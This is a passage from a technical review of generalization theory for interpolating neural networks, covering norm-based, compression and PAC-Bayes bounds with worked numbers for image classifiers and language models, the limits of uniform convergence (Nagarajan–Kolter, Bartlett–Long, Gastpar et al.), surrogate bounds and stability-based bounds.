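Assuming norms near 1 is also optimistic. A layer that passes on 512 numbers unchanged has a spectral norm of 1 but a Frobenius norm of √512, or about 22.6. Fifty such layers leave the input unchanged, yet the product of their Frobenius norms exceeds 10^67. In classification, the bounds also divide by the margin, the amount by which the correct category's score exceeds the highest other score. Dividing by the margin cancels the effect of multiplying a whole layer by ten, but the outputs here are no larger than the inputs, so the margin can't make up for the product.

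Spectral norms avoid this problem but bring in other factors. A 2017 bound by Peter Bartlett, Dylan Foster and Matus Telgarsky uses the product of the layers' spectral norms. Golowich and colleagues point out that, for a network with L layers trained on n samples, this bound is always at least that product times √(L³/n). With 50,000 samples, the bound is vacuous for networks of 37 layers or more, even if the product is 1.

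A better proof cannot remove the product of the norms from these bounds. *Approximation bounds for norm constrained deep neural networks* (Maiale, Trofimova and De Marinis, 2025) measures a layer by the largest sum of absolute weights into any of its neurons. If the product of these norms can be as large as K, the class contains a two-neuron network that multiplies one input by K/2. Functions this steep can match random signs closely, so for K = 9,100, 50,000 samples and an input of typical size 1, the Rademacher complexity of the class is at least 14. A useful bound for a network with norms this large has to use some other property of the network.

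Fitting noise also increases the norms. A class that can fit every pattern of 50,000 random signs has a Rademacher complexity of 1, so by the √L bound a 50-layer class of this kind must allow a product of norms of at least 24. This minimum grows like √n, which cancels the √n in the bound's denominator, so more data never improves the bound for purely random labels.

### Low rank, short distances and smooth functions

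*Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks* (Ledent, Alves and Lei, 2025) builds on the observation that the layers of deep trained networks tend to have approximately low rank, meaning that each passes on only a few independent numbers. Its bound requires on the order of width × rank × L² samples, where L is the number of layers. Leaving out constants and logarithms, that is about 82,000 samples for four layers of width 512 and rank 10, compared with 4.2 million at full rank. For 50 layers of the same width and rank, it is 12.8 million. The norms still matter if the rank is only approximately low, but the product of the spectral norms is then raised to a small power. In a typical case, a product of 9,100 adds a factor of only 1.4.

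Weights often move only a short distance from their random starting values, and some bounds use this. In *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks*, Lei and Xie (2026) multiply the distance each hidden neuron's weights have moved by the size of its output weights, and add up the results. Their bound covers only networks with one hidden layer. It grows only logarithmically with the width, and they report values below 1 for networks with far more parameters than samples. Bounds for deeper networks also use the distance from the starting values, but they still multiply it by the product of the spectral norms of the full weight matrices.

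Nakhleh and Nowak (2026), in *Deep Neural Variation Spaces*, asked what depth adds if the absolute weights into each neuron can't sum to more than 1 after the first layer. For ReLU networks with a single input, they found that it adds almost nothing, since the class at any depth is at most a constant factor larger than the class with one hidden layer. This is consistent with the ten tents that produced 1,024 segments, because those tents need large weights. Each tent has output weights 2 and −4, whose absolute values sum to 6, and over ten tents this multiplies to about 60 million. Scaling the weights down to meet the limit makes the zigzag about 60 million times lower. With several inputs, such networks can't oscillate quickly in any direction either. Much of the extra power of depth therefore comes from layers that magnify their inputs, which is also what makes the bounds large.

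Bapu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Architecture Independent Generalization Bounds for Overparametrized Deep ReLU Networks*, proved a bound that contains neither depth nor width. It applies when there are at most as many samples as input coordinates, which for MNIST means at most 784 of the 60,000 images. They construct the network without training it. Its first layer does minimum-norm linear regression and its other layers pass the result on unchanged, so depth makes no difference. The bound measures how far the test examples lie from the nearest training examples, labels included. It came within 22% of the true test error on average in their MNIST experiments, but computing it requires a labelled test set, which could be used to measure the test error directly.

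### Bounds that depend on the length of a description

The union bound gives every network in a finite class the same share of the failure probability δ, but the shares don't have to be equal. Before seeing the data, we can assign each network h a prior probability P(h) and allow Hoeffding's inequality to fail for h with probability δ·P(h). The failure probabilities still add up to at most δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, every network then satisfies

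true error ≤ training error + √((log(1/P(h)) + log(1/δ)) / (2n))

The bound depends on the prior probability of the network that training returns, rather than on the size of the class. Any prior that doesn't depend on the data gives a valid bound, though a poor choice gives a loose one.

One convenient prior favours networks with short descriptions. If a file of C bits is enough to reconstruct the network, log(1/P(h)) is at most C·log 2 + 2·log C. Wilson's recipe is to train a network with any method, record its training error, measure the size of the stored file and put both numbers into the formula. The number of parameters and the depth affect the bound only if they make the file longer.

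For 50,000 samples and 95% confidence, the bound on the generalisation gap is 10 percentage points for a file of 180 bytes and 24 for a file of 1,000 bytes. It reaches 100 points at about 18,000 bytes. The network with three hidden layers in the random-label experiment takes up 6.9 million bytes, so it would have to shrink by a factor of almost 400 before the bound became informative.

A network that has memorised random labels can't be compressed into a small file. Anyone with the images and the network can recover the labels, so the file must be at least about as long as the shortest description of them. For 50,000 labels chosen at random from ten categories, that is about 21,000 bytes, which makes the bound on the gap at least 107 percentage points. This type of bound therefore passes the test that Zhang and colleagues proposed, because it can be small for true labels but must be useless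 for random ones.

The compression bound does worse when the labels are partly wrong. If 10% of the labels are wrong at random, an interpolating network must store which ones are wrong and what they are, which takes at least 0.79 bits per training label. Even the sharpest version of the bound for zero training error then stays above 42%, however many samples there are. In principle, a network could interpolate these labels and make errors on little more than 10% of new ones.

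A PAC-Bayes bound (the name stands for "probably approximately correct") replaces the single network with a distribution Q over networks. With probability at least 1 − δ,

average true error ≤ average training error + √((KL(Q‖P) + log(n/δ) + 2) / (2n − 1))

Both averages are over networks drawn from Q. KL(Q‖P), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much information it takes to get from the prior P to Q. Suppose the prior spreads a weight evenly between −1 and 1. If the network works only when this weight lies in an interval of width 0.02, the weight adds log 100, or 4.6, to the divergence. If any value in an interval of width 1 works, it adds only 0.7. A network therefore gets a small bound, even with millions of weights, if they can all vary widely without hurting its accuracy.

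### Numbers for image classifiers

In 2017, Dziugaite and Roy obtained the first non-vacuous bound of this kind for a deep network, 16.1% on MNIST with the ten digits grouped into two classes. They searched for the distribution Q that minimises the bound, so the guarantee covers a network with weights sampled afresh from Q.

In *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022) train networks to have short descriptions. They let the weights move from their random starting values only within a random subspace of much lower dimension, so a short list of numbers determines all the weights. They round these numbers to a few levels learned during training and encode the result compactly. With 1,000 numbers, seven levels and 2.5 bits per number, the file has about 2,700 bits (340 bytes), and the gap in the bound is 14 points for 50,000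 samples. A smaller subspace gives a shorter file but a higher training error, so they choose the combination with the lowest bound.

| Data set | Error of guessing | Bound, prior fixed in advance | Bound, prior fitted to part of the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 90% | 11.6% | 1.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 90% | 32.8% | 10.1% |
| CIFAR10 | 90% | 58.2% | 16.6% |
| CIFAR100 | 99% | 94.6% | 44.4% |
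| ImageNet | 99.9% | 93.5% | 40.9% |

With a prior fixed in advance, the bounds are all below the error rate of random guessing but far above that of real networks. Ordinary ResNets have a test error of about 6% on CIFAR10, roughly a tenth of the bound.

The bounds in the last column are much better because the method trains a network on part of the training data, centres the prior on it, and computes the bound on the remaining data. Lotfi and colleagues show why such bounds explain little. They measured the error of the network at the centre of the prior on the remaining data and applied Hoeffding's inequality, as one would with a test set. The resulting bound was competitive with earlier data-dependent PAC-Bayes bounds and sometimes better. The final weights are close to the centre of the prior here, and a PAC-Bayes bound limits only how much the network can overfit in moving from the prior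 to those weights.

*Information on trajectories* (2026) isolates the effect of the prior's centre in an experiment on the last layer of a deep network. On the same data, the bound was 41.7 with the prior centred on zero and 0.153 with it centred on weights that training had already found. The measured error on new data was 0.078.

Some newer bounds cover the network that people would use in practice. *Escaping Parameter Space* (2026) gives a bound of 13.0% on CIFAR10 for a ResNet-18 trained in the ordinary way, without compression or random weights. An earlier 2026 bound for the same architecture was 17.36%, for a network with a test error of 5.8%. The newer method gives 2.6% on MNIST but is vacuous for a vision transformer on CIFAR100, where its three terms total 99.3%. It splits the training data into five folds and also uses the test images, so it too relies partly on held-out data.

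*Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes* (2026) places the prior on data distributions instead of weights. For a convolutional network with 4.2 million parameters on MNIST, its bound is 8.78% and the test error is 0.82%. A conventional bound for the same network is 947%. The best recent bounds for image classifiers are about 3 to 11 times the test error.

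### Numbers for language models

Large language models, by contrast, usually don't fit their training data exactly. When computing power is divided most efficiently between model size and data, a model is trained on about 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter, mostly once each, and its training loss stays far from zero. Bounds for these models show how well the compression argument works for very large networks, but not whether it explains generalisation when the fit is exact.

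Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, measure the loss in nats per token, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token. Guessing among V = 50,000 possible tokens costs about 11 nats. They round each parameter to b bits and define the complexity as C = (parameters/tokens)·b·log 2. The gap between the true loss and the training loss is then at most

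C·log V + √(2C) + Σ√C + (loss due to rounding)

where Σ measures how much the loss varies from token to token. With b = 3, C is about 0.1 and the gap comes to about 1.8 nats. A model with a training loss of 2 then has a guaranteed loss of at most 3.8. On average (a geometric mean), it gives the correct token a probability of about 1 in 7 on the training data, and the guarantee for new tokens is about 1 in 45.

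The bound with b = 4 improved with model size on the Pythia models, which start at 70 million parameters, as did the loss itself. The guarantee only covers new tokens drawn after contexts that appear in the training data. A guarantee for new documents has to count documents instead of tokens as samples. Because models have hundreds of times more parameters than training documents, this requires compression that ruins their performance.

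Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, found a much shorter description by encoding the training process instead of the weights:

1. A student model generates many candidate batches of text, using a random seed that the person decoding the file also has.
2. A teacher model, trained on real data, picks one of them in such a way that the chosen batch looks like a sample from the teacher.
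3. The file records only the number of the chosen batch, and the student trains on it.

The person decoding can repeat every step without the teacher. Each choice costs about as many bits as the divergence between the two models. If the student gives each of two possible words a probability of 50% and the teacher gives them 60% and 40%, a choice costs about 0.03 bits, whereas recording the exact word would cost 1 bit. (A fixed cost of about 5 bits per batch is negligible when batches are large.)

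For efficiently trained language models, the file needs close to 1 bit per parameter, and this number falls as models grow. The formula of Finzi and colleagues gives a gap of about 0.7 nats at 1 bit per parameter, compared with about 2.1 at 4 bits. For models with billions of parameters, Qiu and colleagues report tighter bounds than 4-bit rounding would give even if rounding did not make the model's predictions worse. They also found that the bound is best after about one pass over 100 million tokens, because further passes lengthen the file faster than they lower the training loss.

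These bounds apply to the student, which imitates the teacher but is a separate model. Calculating the file's length takes about 2.3 times as much computation as ordinary training, and creating the file itself can be prohibitively slow.

Finzi and colleagues estimated the information stored in the Pythia models from their training curves and found that it grows roughly like the square root of the number of parameters. If the number of parameters grows in proportion to the number of training tokens n, C falls like n^(−1/2). The gap would then shrink at the rate of the slowest-shrinking term in the bound, √(2C), which falls like n^(−1/4). This estimate is not a rigorous description length, but the method of Qiu and colleagues gives one, and it shows the same kind of decline.

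The same approach can cover further training of a finished model. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes only the change in the weights, since anyone reconstructing the model already has the earlier version. The bound therefore limits only the overfitting that occurs during the further training.

### Do these bounds explain good prediction?

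Wilson thinks these bounds give informative numbers. On this view, a flexible network biased towards simple solutions can fit noise and still predict well when the data have structure, and the description length measures how simple the solution is. The strongest evidence for this is that larger models can have shorter descriptions. Qiu and colleagues found that the file needed to reach a fixed level of loss became shorter as the number of parameters grew a hundredfold, whereas one would expect a longer file from counting parameters.

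Wilson also cites a bound of 16.6% on CIFAR10 as surprisingly tight. That number is from the last column of the table, where the prior depends on part of the training data. Lotfi and colleagues, who include Wilson, argue that only bounds with a prior fixed in advance help explain why networks predict well. For CIFAR10 that bound is 58.2%, which supports the claim that simplicity is part of the explanation but leaves most of the network's accuracy unexplained.

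Critics also object that the bounds often apply to a different network from the one that was trained. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) points out that many hold only for networks with random weights and that others require compression first. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, argue that the tightness of the bounds by Lotfi and colleagues reflects the compression scheme more than the original network. This objection is serious for interpolation because compression shortens the file by allowing some training error, so a bound on the compressed network doesn't show why a network that fits every example exactly predicts well. If the two networks make nearly the same predictions, the bound carries over to the original with their rate of disagreement added, but that rate has to be measured on new data.

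The bounds also leave open why training produces a compressible network, as Finzi and colleagues acknowledge.

### Which measures follow the test error?

A bound that is far too large could still be useful if it rose and fell with the test error. Yiding Jiang and colleagues in 2019 and Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and colleagues in 2020 tested many measures in large comparisons. Such comparisons often check only whether a measure moves in the same direction as the test error when a setting changes. According to Zhang and Louis, no single measure passed this test for every kind of change.

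Zhang and Louis ran a stricter test by making small changes to training that hardly affect the test error. They trained a ResNet-50 on between 100 and 50,000 Fashion-MNIST images and computed the path norm, which sums the products of weights along all paths through the network.

| Training method | Path norm with few images | Change as the number of images grows |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent with momentum, step size 0.01 | about 100,000 | Falls steadily |
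| Adam, step size 0.01 | about 0.1 | Goes up and down |
| Adam, step size 0.001 | 100,000 to 1 million | Falls by a factor of about 10,000 |

The path norm also kept changing after the network had fitted every training image. It continued to rise with Adam at the larger step size and slowly fell with momentum. A convergence rate inferred from the path norm would therefore differ for each training method, although the networks predict about equally well.

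Zhang and Louis trace part of the problem to networks whose predictions don't change when all the weights in a layer grow by the same factor. They prove that training such a network with a fixed step size and a penalty on large weights gives the same predictions at every step as a matched run with an exponentially growing step size. The weights in the two runs can differ by orders of magnitude, so a measure based on their size can give very different values for the same predictor.

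One PAC-Bayes measure, with its prior centred on zero, was much less sensitive to the training method. But it gave nearly the same values for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR10, whose test errors are very different and fall at different rates as n grows. It also changed little when labels were wrong.

The measure that did best is the probability that a network with randomly drawn weights fits the training set, which is closely related to the volumes that Madhow and Wang compare. If random weights fit 10,000 two-category labels with probability e^(−1,000), a typical network that fits them has an error rate of at most about 10%. For coin-toss labels the probability averages 2^(−10,000), and the bound rises to 50%, the same as guessing. The bound was close to the test error in the experiments, ranked the three data sets correctly, increased smoothly with the share of wrong labels and fell with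 the error as n grew. Zhang and Louis compute the probability with a Gaussian process, which approximates a very wide network at random initialisation. The bound is therefore the same for every training method and can't reflect anything a network gains by learning its own features.

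## Can any guarantee over a whole class explain interpolating networks?

Most of the bounds in the last section are far above the test error. Better proofs might tighten them, or the method behind them might be unable to produce tight bounds. Many of the bounds rely on uniform convergence, a guarantee that covers every predictor in a class at once. In 2019 two researchers at Carnegie Mellon University argued that for some interpolating models no such guarantee can be informative, however carefully one chooses the class.

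### Bounds that grow as data are added

In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) trained fully connected networks with five layers of 1,024 neurons on MNIST samples of different sizes n. They updated the weights after each image and stopped when 99% of the training images had a margin of at least 10.

The test error fell like n^(−0.43), where n is the number of training examples. The distance of the weights from their starting values grew at least as fast as n^0.4, and the product of the layers' spectral norms grew roughly in proportion to n. Norm-based bounds have both quantities in the numerator and √n in the denominator. Two such bounds, one by Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky and one by Neyshabur and colleagues, grew at least as fast as n^0.68. Ten times as much data therefore divided the test error by about 2.7 and multiplied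 these bounds by at least 4.8. Bounds that count parameters are also vacuous, but they shrink like n^(−1/2).

The growth depends on how the network is built and trained.

| Setting | Test error | Norm-based bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Five layers of 1,024, one image per update | n^(−0.43) | n^0.68 |
| The same, 32 images per update | n^(−0.44) | n^(−0.23) |
| One hidden layer of 50,000, one image per update | n^(−0.35) | n^(−0.066) |

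The bounds do better for shallow networks and for larger batches, but in every row they either rise or fall more slowly than the test error. With n fixed at 16,384, smaller batches lowered the test error slightly but raised the bounds about a hundredfold.

Measuring distance from a different centre doesn't help. Two networks trained from the same initial weights on separate samples ended up far apart, and the distance between them also grew with n. Yet every network on the straight line between them had the same test error. Training can end anywhere in a wide region of equally accurate networks, and the region widens as data are added.

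### The tightest bound that uniform convergence can give

A class of networks with limited norms still contains many that training would never return. Nagarajan and Kolter removed all of those, in four steps:

1. Choose a collection of training sets that contains the one we draw with probability at least 1 − δ.
2. Keep only the predictors that the algorithm returns on training sets in this collection.
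3. Pair every one of these predictors with every training set in the collection, and find the largest difference between the predictor's error on that set and its true error.
4. Pick the collection that makes this largest difference as small as possible.

Every uniform convergence bound for the algorithm is at least as large as the result. Step 3 pairs predictors with data sets they were not trained on. This is usually harmless, because such a data set is just a test set. Problems arise when a data set is as likely as any other but is the worst possible one for a particular predictor.

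### A linear classifier with one useful input

In the simplest example, labels are +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each input has one signal coordinate, equal to the label times 2/√n, and D noise coordinates, which are independent Gaussian variables with variance 32/D. The classifier computes a weighted sum of the coordinates and predicts its sign. Training starts with all weights at zero and takes one gradient step per training example. Each step adds the example's coordinates, multiplied by its label, to the weights.

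After training on n examples, the signal weight is 2√n and the noise weights are a sum of n random vectors. For n = 1,000 and D = 1,000,000, the table shows the classifier's output multiplied by the correct label. A positive total means a correct prediction. The noise from the other examples also adds a random amount of typical size 1 to each total.

| Input | From the signal | From the example's own noise | Total |
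|---|---|---|---|
| Training example | 4 | +32 | about 36 |
| New example | 4 | none | about 4 |
| Training example with its noise reversed | 4 | −32 | about −28 |

The classifier fits every training example and misclassifies about 0.004% of new ones. But it misclassifies every training example if we reverse the sign of all the noise coordinates and leave the signal and labels unchanged.

Gaussian noise is symmetric, so the reversed training set is exactly as likely as the original. Suppose the collection in step 1 leaves out 5% of training sets. The original and the reversed version each fall outside it at most 5% of the time, so both are inside in at least 90% of draws. Step 3 then pairs a classifier that is almost always right on new data with a data set on which it is always wrong, and the difference is 99.99 percentage points or more. Leaving out that data set would remove the gap for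 one classifier, but each classifier has its own bad data set, and the collection can leave out only 5% of training sets in total.

Nagarajan and Kolter prove this for every δ below 1/4 when D is large enough compared with n. A norm-based bound does no better here. The weights have norm 6√n, the inputs have length about 5.7 and the margin is about 36, so if D grows with n, the bound is about 6√n × 5.7/(36√n), or 0.94 before constants, at every sample size.

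Setting the noise weights to zero leaves a classifier with one weight and an excellent ordinary bound. The theorem shows that uniform convergence cannot extend that bound to the original classifier in this setting. It also gives a weaker result for the usual PAC-Bayes bounds for a single network, which stay above about 22 percentage points.

In another example, with an infinitely wide network that has exponential activations and a frozen hidden layer, the number of noise coordinates only has to grow like log n.

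### Two spheres

Nagarajan and Kolter then looked for the same effect in an ordinary ReLU network. The inputs were points in 1,000 dimensions, with one category spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1 and the other over a sphere of radius 1.1 with the same centre. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 100,000 neurons until 99% of the data reached a margin of 10.

As the number of training points n grew from 4,096 to 65,536, the test error fell like n^(−1/2). The bad data set consists of the training points, each moved along its radius onto the other sphere and given the opposite label. It has the same distribution as real data, yet the network misclassified all of it, even with about 60,000 training points.

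The network's decision boundary should lie between the spheres, and near most new points it does. Near a training point on the inner sphere, it bulges out past the outer sphere, and near a training point on the outer sphere, it dents inwards. New points rarely land in these distortions because random points in 1,000 dimensions are far apart. The distortions resemble the narrow spikes of the interpolating constructions, although here gradient descent produced them and the labels contain no noise.

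They conjecture that large networks in general learn a boundary that is simple overall but has many microscopic fluctuations around the training data. The evidence for this is thin. When they increased the outer radius from 1.1 to 2, the network classified both the test data and the moved points perfectly, and the argument no longer applied. The argument also weakens if the sample is too large for the network. The demonstration is empirical, because nobody has a formula for what this network learns.

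### A guarantee needs only one side

Bartlett and Long (2020), in *Failures of model-dependent generalization bounds for least-norm interpolation*, object that the argument rules out too little, because the bound in step 3 limits the difference between training error and true error in both directions. To show that a predictor is accurate, we only need to know that inaccurate predictors rarely do well on the training data. The examples don't rule out such a guarantee, because they show an accurate predictor doing badly on an unlucky data set.

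This is correct, as the linear example illustrates. Every classifier left after step 2 has a tiny true error, so its true error can't exceed its training error by much on any data set. But we know this only because we calculated the true errors directly, which makes the one-sided bound circular. Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge that their result doesn't cover one-sided bounds. They reply that existing techniques bound both sides and are hard to make purely one-sided.

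### Bounding a simpler stand-in

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, accept that uniform convergence fails for the learned predictor and apply it to another one, which they call a surrogate. For a learned predictor f and a surrogate q, write E for true error and Eₙ for training error. Then

E(f) − Eₙ(f) = [E(f) − E(q)] + [E(q) − Eₙ(q)] + [Eₙ(q) − Eₙ(f)]

Only the middle bracket needs uniform convergence, and only over the surrogates. We have to control the other two by some other means.

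They tried this on minimum-norm linear regression, where some interpolating models overfit benignly. With noise variance σ², the gap E(f) − Eₙ(f) tends to σ² in the benign case, but they prove that any two-sided uniform bound on the gap stays above 1.5σ². Such a bound cannot show that the excess error is below half the noise variance.

Their surrogate is the minimum-norm interpolant of the same inputs with the noise removed from the labels. In the earlier example with 1,000 samples, ten strong directions and 100,000 weak ones, fitting the noise adds 2% of the noise variance σ² to the error, so the learned predictor's true error is about 1.02σ². The surrogate's average error on the noisy training labels and its true error are both about σ², so the middle bracket is close to zero. Uniform convergence bounds that bracket, and the benign-overfitting analysis of Bartlett and colleagues accounts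 for the remaining 0.02σ². Negrea and colleagues first claimed slightly weaker conditions than that analysis needs, but another researcher found an error, and the corrected theorem has the same conditions.

The trade-off can be measured in their other example, where inputs are strings of d bits and the label depends on whether more than half of the bits are 1. The learning algorithm returns the correct rule, except that it gives the wrong answer on each string formed by flipping every bit of a training input. With d = 100 and n = 1,000, its error is below 10^(−26), but the two-sided uniform bound is nearly 100%, by the same reflection argument.

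The surrogate forgets the first k bits of every training input and replaces them with random ones. Leaving out a negligible term, the resulting bound on the original algorithm's error is

1.67·√(n·((d − k)·n + 1)) / 2^k

For k = 10 the guarantee is about 15, which is vacuous. For k = 20, which means forgetting a fifth of each input, it is 0.014, or 1.4%.

Both examples have an explicit formula for the learned predictor, which makes it possible to find a surrogate and show that the two have nearly the same error. Both steps are hard for a trained deep network. Bounds on compressed networks have the same difficulty, and Nagarajan and Kolter suggest that compression may work by removing the microscopic fluctuations.

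### Counting only predictors that fit the data

Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, keep the learned predictor but restrict the class to predictors with zero error on the training set. This removes the pairs that caused the trouble, because a classifier that gets the reversed data set entirely wrong is not in the class when that data set is the training set. The idea is old for noiseless data, and three of the researchers had proposed it for noisy data in an earlier paper.

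They study linear regression with Gaussian features and Gaussian noise. Let T be the sum of the features' variances, which is also the average squared length of an input. With high probability, every set of weights that interpolates the n samples and has norm at most B satisfies

expected squared error ≤ (1 + γ)·B²·T/n

where γ goes to zero as n grows. A sharper version leaves a few strong directions out of T. To use the bound we also need to know how small the norm of an interpolating solution can be. If the true weights have norm b, the minimum-norm interpolant has norm at most about b + σ·√(n/T). Substituting this for B gives

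expected squared error ≤ about (σ + b·√(T/n))²

As with random labels in the last section, the norm grows with the amount of noise to fit, and this cancels the n in the denominator. The bound is then the noise variance plus terms that vanish if T/n does. In the running example, let σ² = 0.25 and b = 1. The weak directions have a total variance of 1, so the norm is at most about 16.8. The bound is 16.8²/1,000 = 0.283, and the unavoidable error is 0.25.

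The constant in front of B²T/n has to be exactly 1 in the limit, because with a constant of 2 the bound would tend to 0.5 and could not be used to prove that the excess error vanishes. Earlier results for general data had the right form but came with a large constant and logarithmic factors. Even for this result, the numbers above are only an illustration, since γ contains a constant that the proof limits to 66. If that constant is 66 and there are ten strong directions, the theorem applies only with at least 44,000 samples.

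The bound recovers the benign overfitting result under slightly weaker conditions. It also covers every low-norm interpolant, including those a training method finds by stopping near the minimum. For a solution whose norm is 10% above the limit in the example, the bound rises to 0.283 × 1.21 = 0.342. This supports the view that low norm is the reason for the accuracy, and it is the best evidence that uniform convergence can explain a case of harmless interpolation with noisy labels.

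The proof depends on Gaussian features, although Koehler and colleagues see no reason why a similar guarantee should not hold more widely. It also covers only linear models.

### Bounds that depend only on the learned model

Bartlett and Long also prove an impossibility theorem for the same minimum-norm regression. It applies to any bound on excess error that depends only on the learned weights, the sample size n and the confidence level, is valid for all distributions of a standard scale, and does not get much worse when the sample grows by up to a factor of two. For any such bound, there are distributions with Gaussian inputs on which the true excess error is at most of order 1/√n, but for most sample sizes the bound stays above a fixed constant on at least half of the training sets.

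The proof compares two situations that lead to the same learned weights:

- **A finite set of inputs.** Draw 2n inputs from a Gaussian distribution and let these be the only inputs that ever occur, all equally likely. About 1.39n samples then hit about n different inputs. Where an input repeats, the minimum-norm solution depends only on the average of its labels.
- **A continuous distribution.** Draw n inputs from the Gaussian distribution itself, so that no input ever repeats. Give each a label that is the average of a random number of noisy labels, chosen to match the repeats in the finite case.

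After merging repeated inputs, training sets from the two situations have the same distribution, so the learned weights do too. In the finite case, a new input often matches a training input. About 35% of the inputs in the finite set appear exactly once in the sample, and the predictor returns a noisy label on each of them, so its overall excess error is at least 0.35σ². In the continuous case, new inputs never match training inputs, and overfitting is benign. A bound that is valid in the finite case must be at least 0.35σ², and it then takes about the same value in the continuous case, where the true excess error is nearly zero.

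The finite case resembles Kohler and Krzyżak's example of repeated inputs, where every near-exact fit fails. Bartlett and Long add that nobody can tell from the learned weights which of the two cases produced them.

Koehler and colleagues explain that this doesn't contradict their theorem because the bounds that Bartlett and Long rule out can't depend on the training error. In the finite case, repeated inputs have conflicting labels, so no predictor fits the data exactly and a guarantee for interpolating predictors doesn't apply. Koehler and colleagues' Gaussian assumption also excludes the finite set.

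### No bound is tight for every distribution

In *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023) study bounds that can depend on the whole training set as well as the learned predictor, as margin and norm-based bounds do. They call a bound uniformly tight if it is close to the true error for every algorithm and every distribution. Their results hold even without label noise.

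Any such bound defines a learning method that returns the predictor with the lowest bound among all those that fit the data. The correct predictor also fits the data, so this method's error is at most the value of the bound at the correct predictor. If there are too few samples for any method to learn every possible target, the bound must therefore be large at the correct predictor for some targets. An algorithm that returns the correct predictor for one of these targets has zero error but a large bound.

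They also show that if a class has VC dimension k and the sample size is at most k/2, every estimate of the true error from the training set and the learned predictor can miss by at least 1/8, or 12.5 percentage points, for at least 49% of the combinations of algorithm and distribution that they consider. The 1/8 could arise as follows. Suppose there are k possible inputs and the class can label them in every way. A sample of k/2 leaves at least half of them unseen. The predictor's error is zero if the correct labels on the unseen inputs match its predictions, and averages at least 1/4 if those labels are coin tosses. The sample and the predictor are the same in both cases, so any estimate is off by at least 1/8 in one of them.

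The network with three hidden layers from the random-label experiment is well inside this range, because its VC dimension is probably more than 30 times the number of training images.

Letting the bound also depend on the algorithm helps in some cases. For an algorithm that ignores the data and always returns the same predictor, the training error is an excellent estimate of the true error. But Gastpar and colleagues prove that an algorithm that learns well cannot also have a bound that is tight for every distribution. Their example uses parity functions, which equal 1 when the number of 1s in a fixed subset of the input bits is odd, and 0 otherwise. Two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs. Suppose a small sample fits two of them, one that the algorithm tends to learn and one that it doesn't. The algorithm's error is then either 0 or 50%, depending on which function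 generated the labels, so any estimate is off by at least 25 percentage points in one of the cases. With arithmetic modulo 11 instead of 2, two such functions disagree on 10 of every 11 inputs, and the unavoidable error in the estimate rises to about 45 points.

This trade-off applies to some neural networks, since certain architectures provably learn suitable sets of parities by gradient descent. But these theorems use "overparameterised" in an unusual sense, to mean that no algorithm can learn all the distributions under consideration from n samples, whatever the number of parameters. A bound could fail on parity functions and still be tight on photographs. Gastpar and colleagues stress that their results can be read in other ways, and there is debate about which published bounds the results cover.

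### When stability can be the explanation

Nagarajan and Kolter suggest algorithmic stability, which involves no class of predictors, as an alternative to uniform convergence. An algorithm is uniformly stable at level β if replacing one training example changes the loss on any case by at most β. When no loss exceeds M, the gap between true and training loss with n training examples is at most of order β + M/√n, up to logarithms. Liu and Lu (2020) proved in *A Tight Lower Bound for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* that the gap can be this large. With 50,000 examples and M = 1, M/√n is about 0.004, so the bound is useful if β is small.

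β can't be small for a predictor that fits noisy labels exactly. If we replace one training label with a fresh noisy label for the same input, the prediction there moves from the old label to the new one, and the squared error on the old example rises from 0 to 2σ² on average. So β is at least about 2σ² at any sample size, and the bound can't show that the excess error is below σ².

Katende (2026), in *A Function-Space Stability Boundary for Generalization in Interpolating Learning Systems*, tries to mark out where stability works. The paper follows two training runs that use the same random choices but differ in one example. If Δₜ is the largest relevant difference between their predictors after t steps, the condition is

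Δₜ₊₁ ≤ aₜ·Δₜ + bₜ

where aₜ measures how much a step magnifies an existing difference and bₜ is the new difference that the changed example introduces. Unrolling this gives a total that Katende calls a certificate, and a small certificate guarantees a small expected gap. With bₜ = 0.001 and aₜ = 0.9, the certificate never exceeds 0.01. With aₜ = 1 it reaches 1 after 1,000 steps, and with aₜ = 1.01 it exceeds 2,000.

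In the other direction, Katende argues that the certificate can't be small for some interpolating methods with small excess error. The example is again minimum-norm regression with benign overfitting, and the proof is only a sketch. The conclusion is plausible, because a small certificate would mean that the loss changes little at every possible input, which the label-swapping argument already rules out.

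In the example with 1,000 samples, swapping one label changes the prediction at that training input by 2σ² in mean square, but at a new input by only about 0.00004σ². Theories based on worst-case stability don't account for this difference, but a measure that averages over new inputs might.

Kharel, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization in Nonlinear Least Squares via Learned Feature Geometry*, do use an average. They study regression with a penalty on large weights, for any sufficiently smooth model, including deep networks. The inputs stay fixed and only the noise in the labels is random. Under a condition on how the fitted predictions respond to small changes in the labels, replacing one label changes the prediction at its input by at most

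4σ²·d_eff/n

in mean square, averaged over the training inputs. The effective dimension d_eff counts how many directions in weight space the trained model really uses to fit its data. It depends on the features after training, unlike the neural tangent kernel at the random start. With σ² = 0.25, n = 10,000 and d_eff = 100, the limit is 0.01. The training algorithm need not find the best solution, because the result covers local minima.

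The result does not extend usefully to interpolation. For a linear model with at least n independent features, d_eff rises to n as the penalty goes to zero, and the bound becomes 4σ². This is within a factor of two of the true value, since an interpolating predictor changes by 2σ² at the input whose label changes. The paper measures error at the training inputs with fresh labels. An interpolating predictor reproduces the noise at those inputs, so this measure doesn't show that it may do well elsewhere.

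### What an informative bound has to depend on

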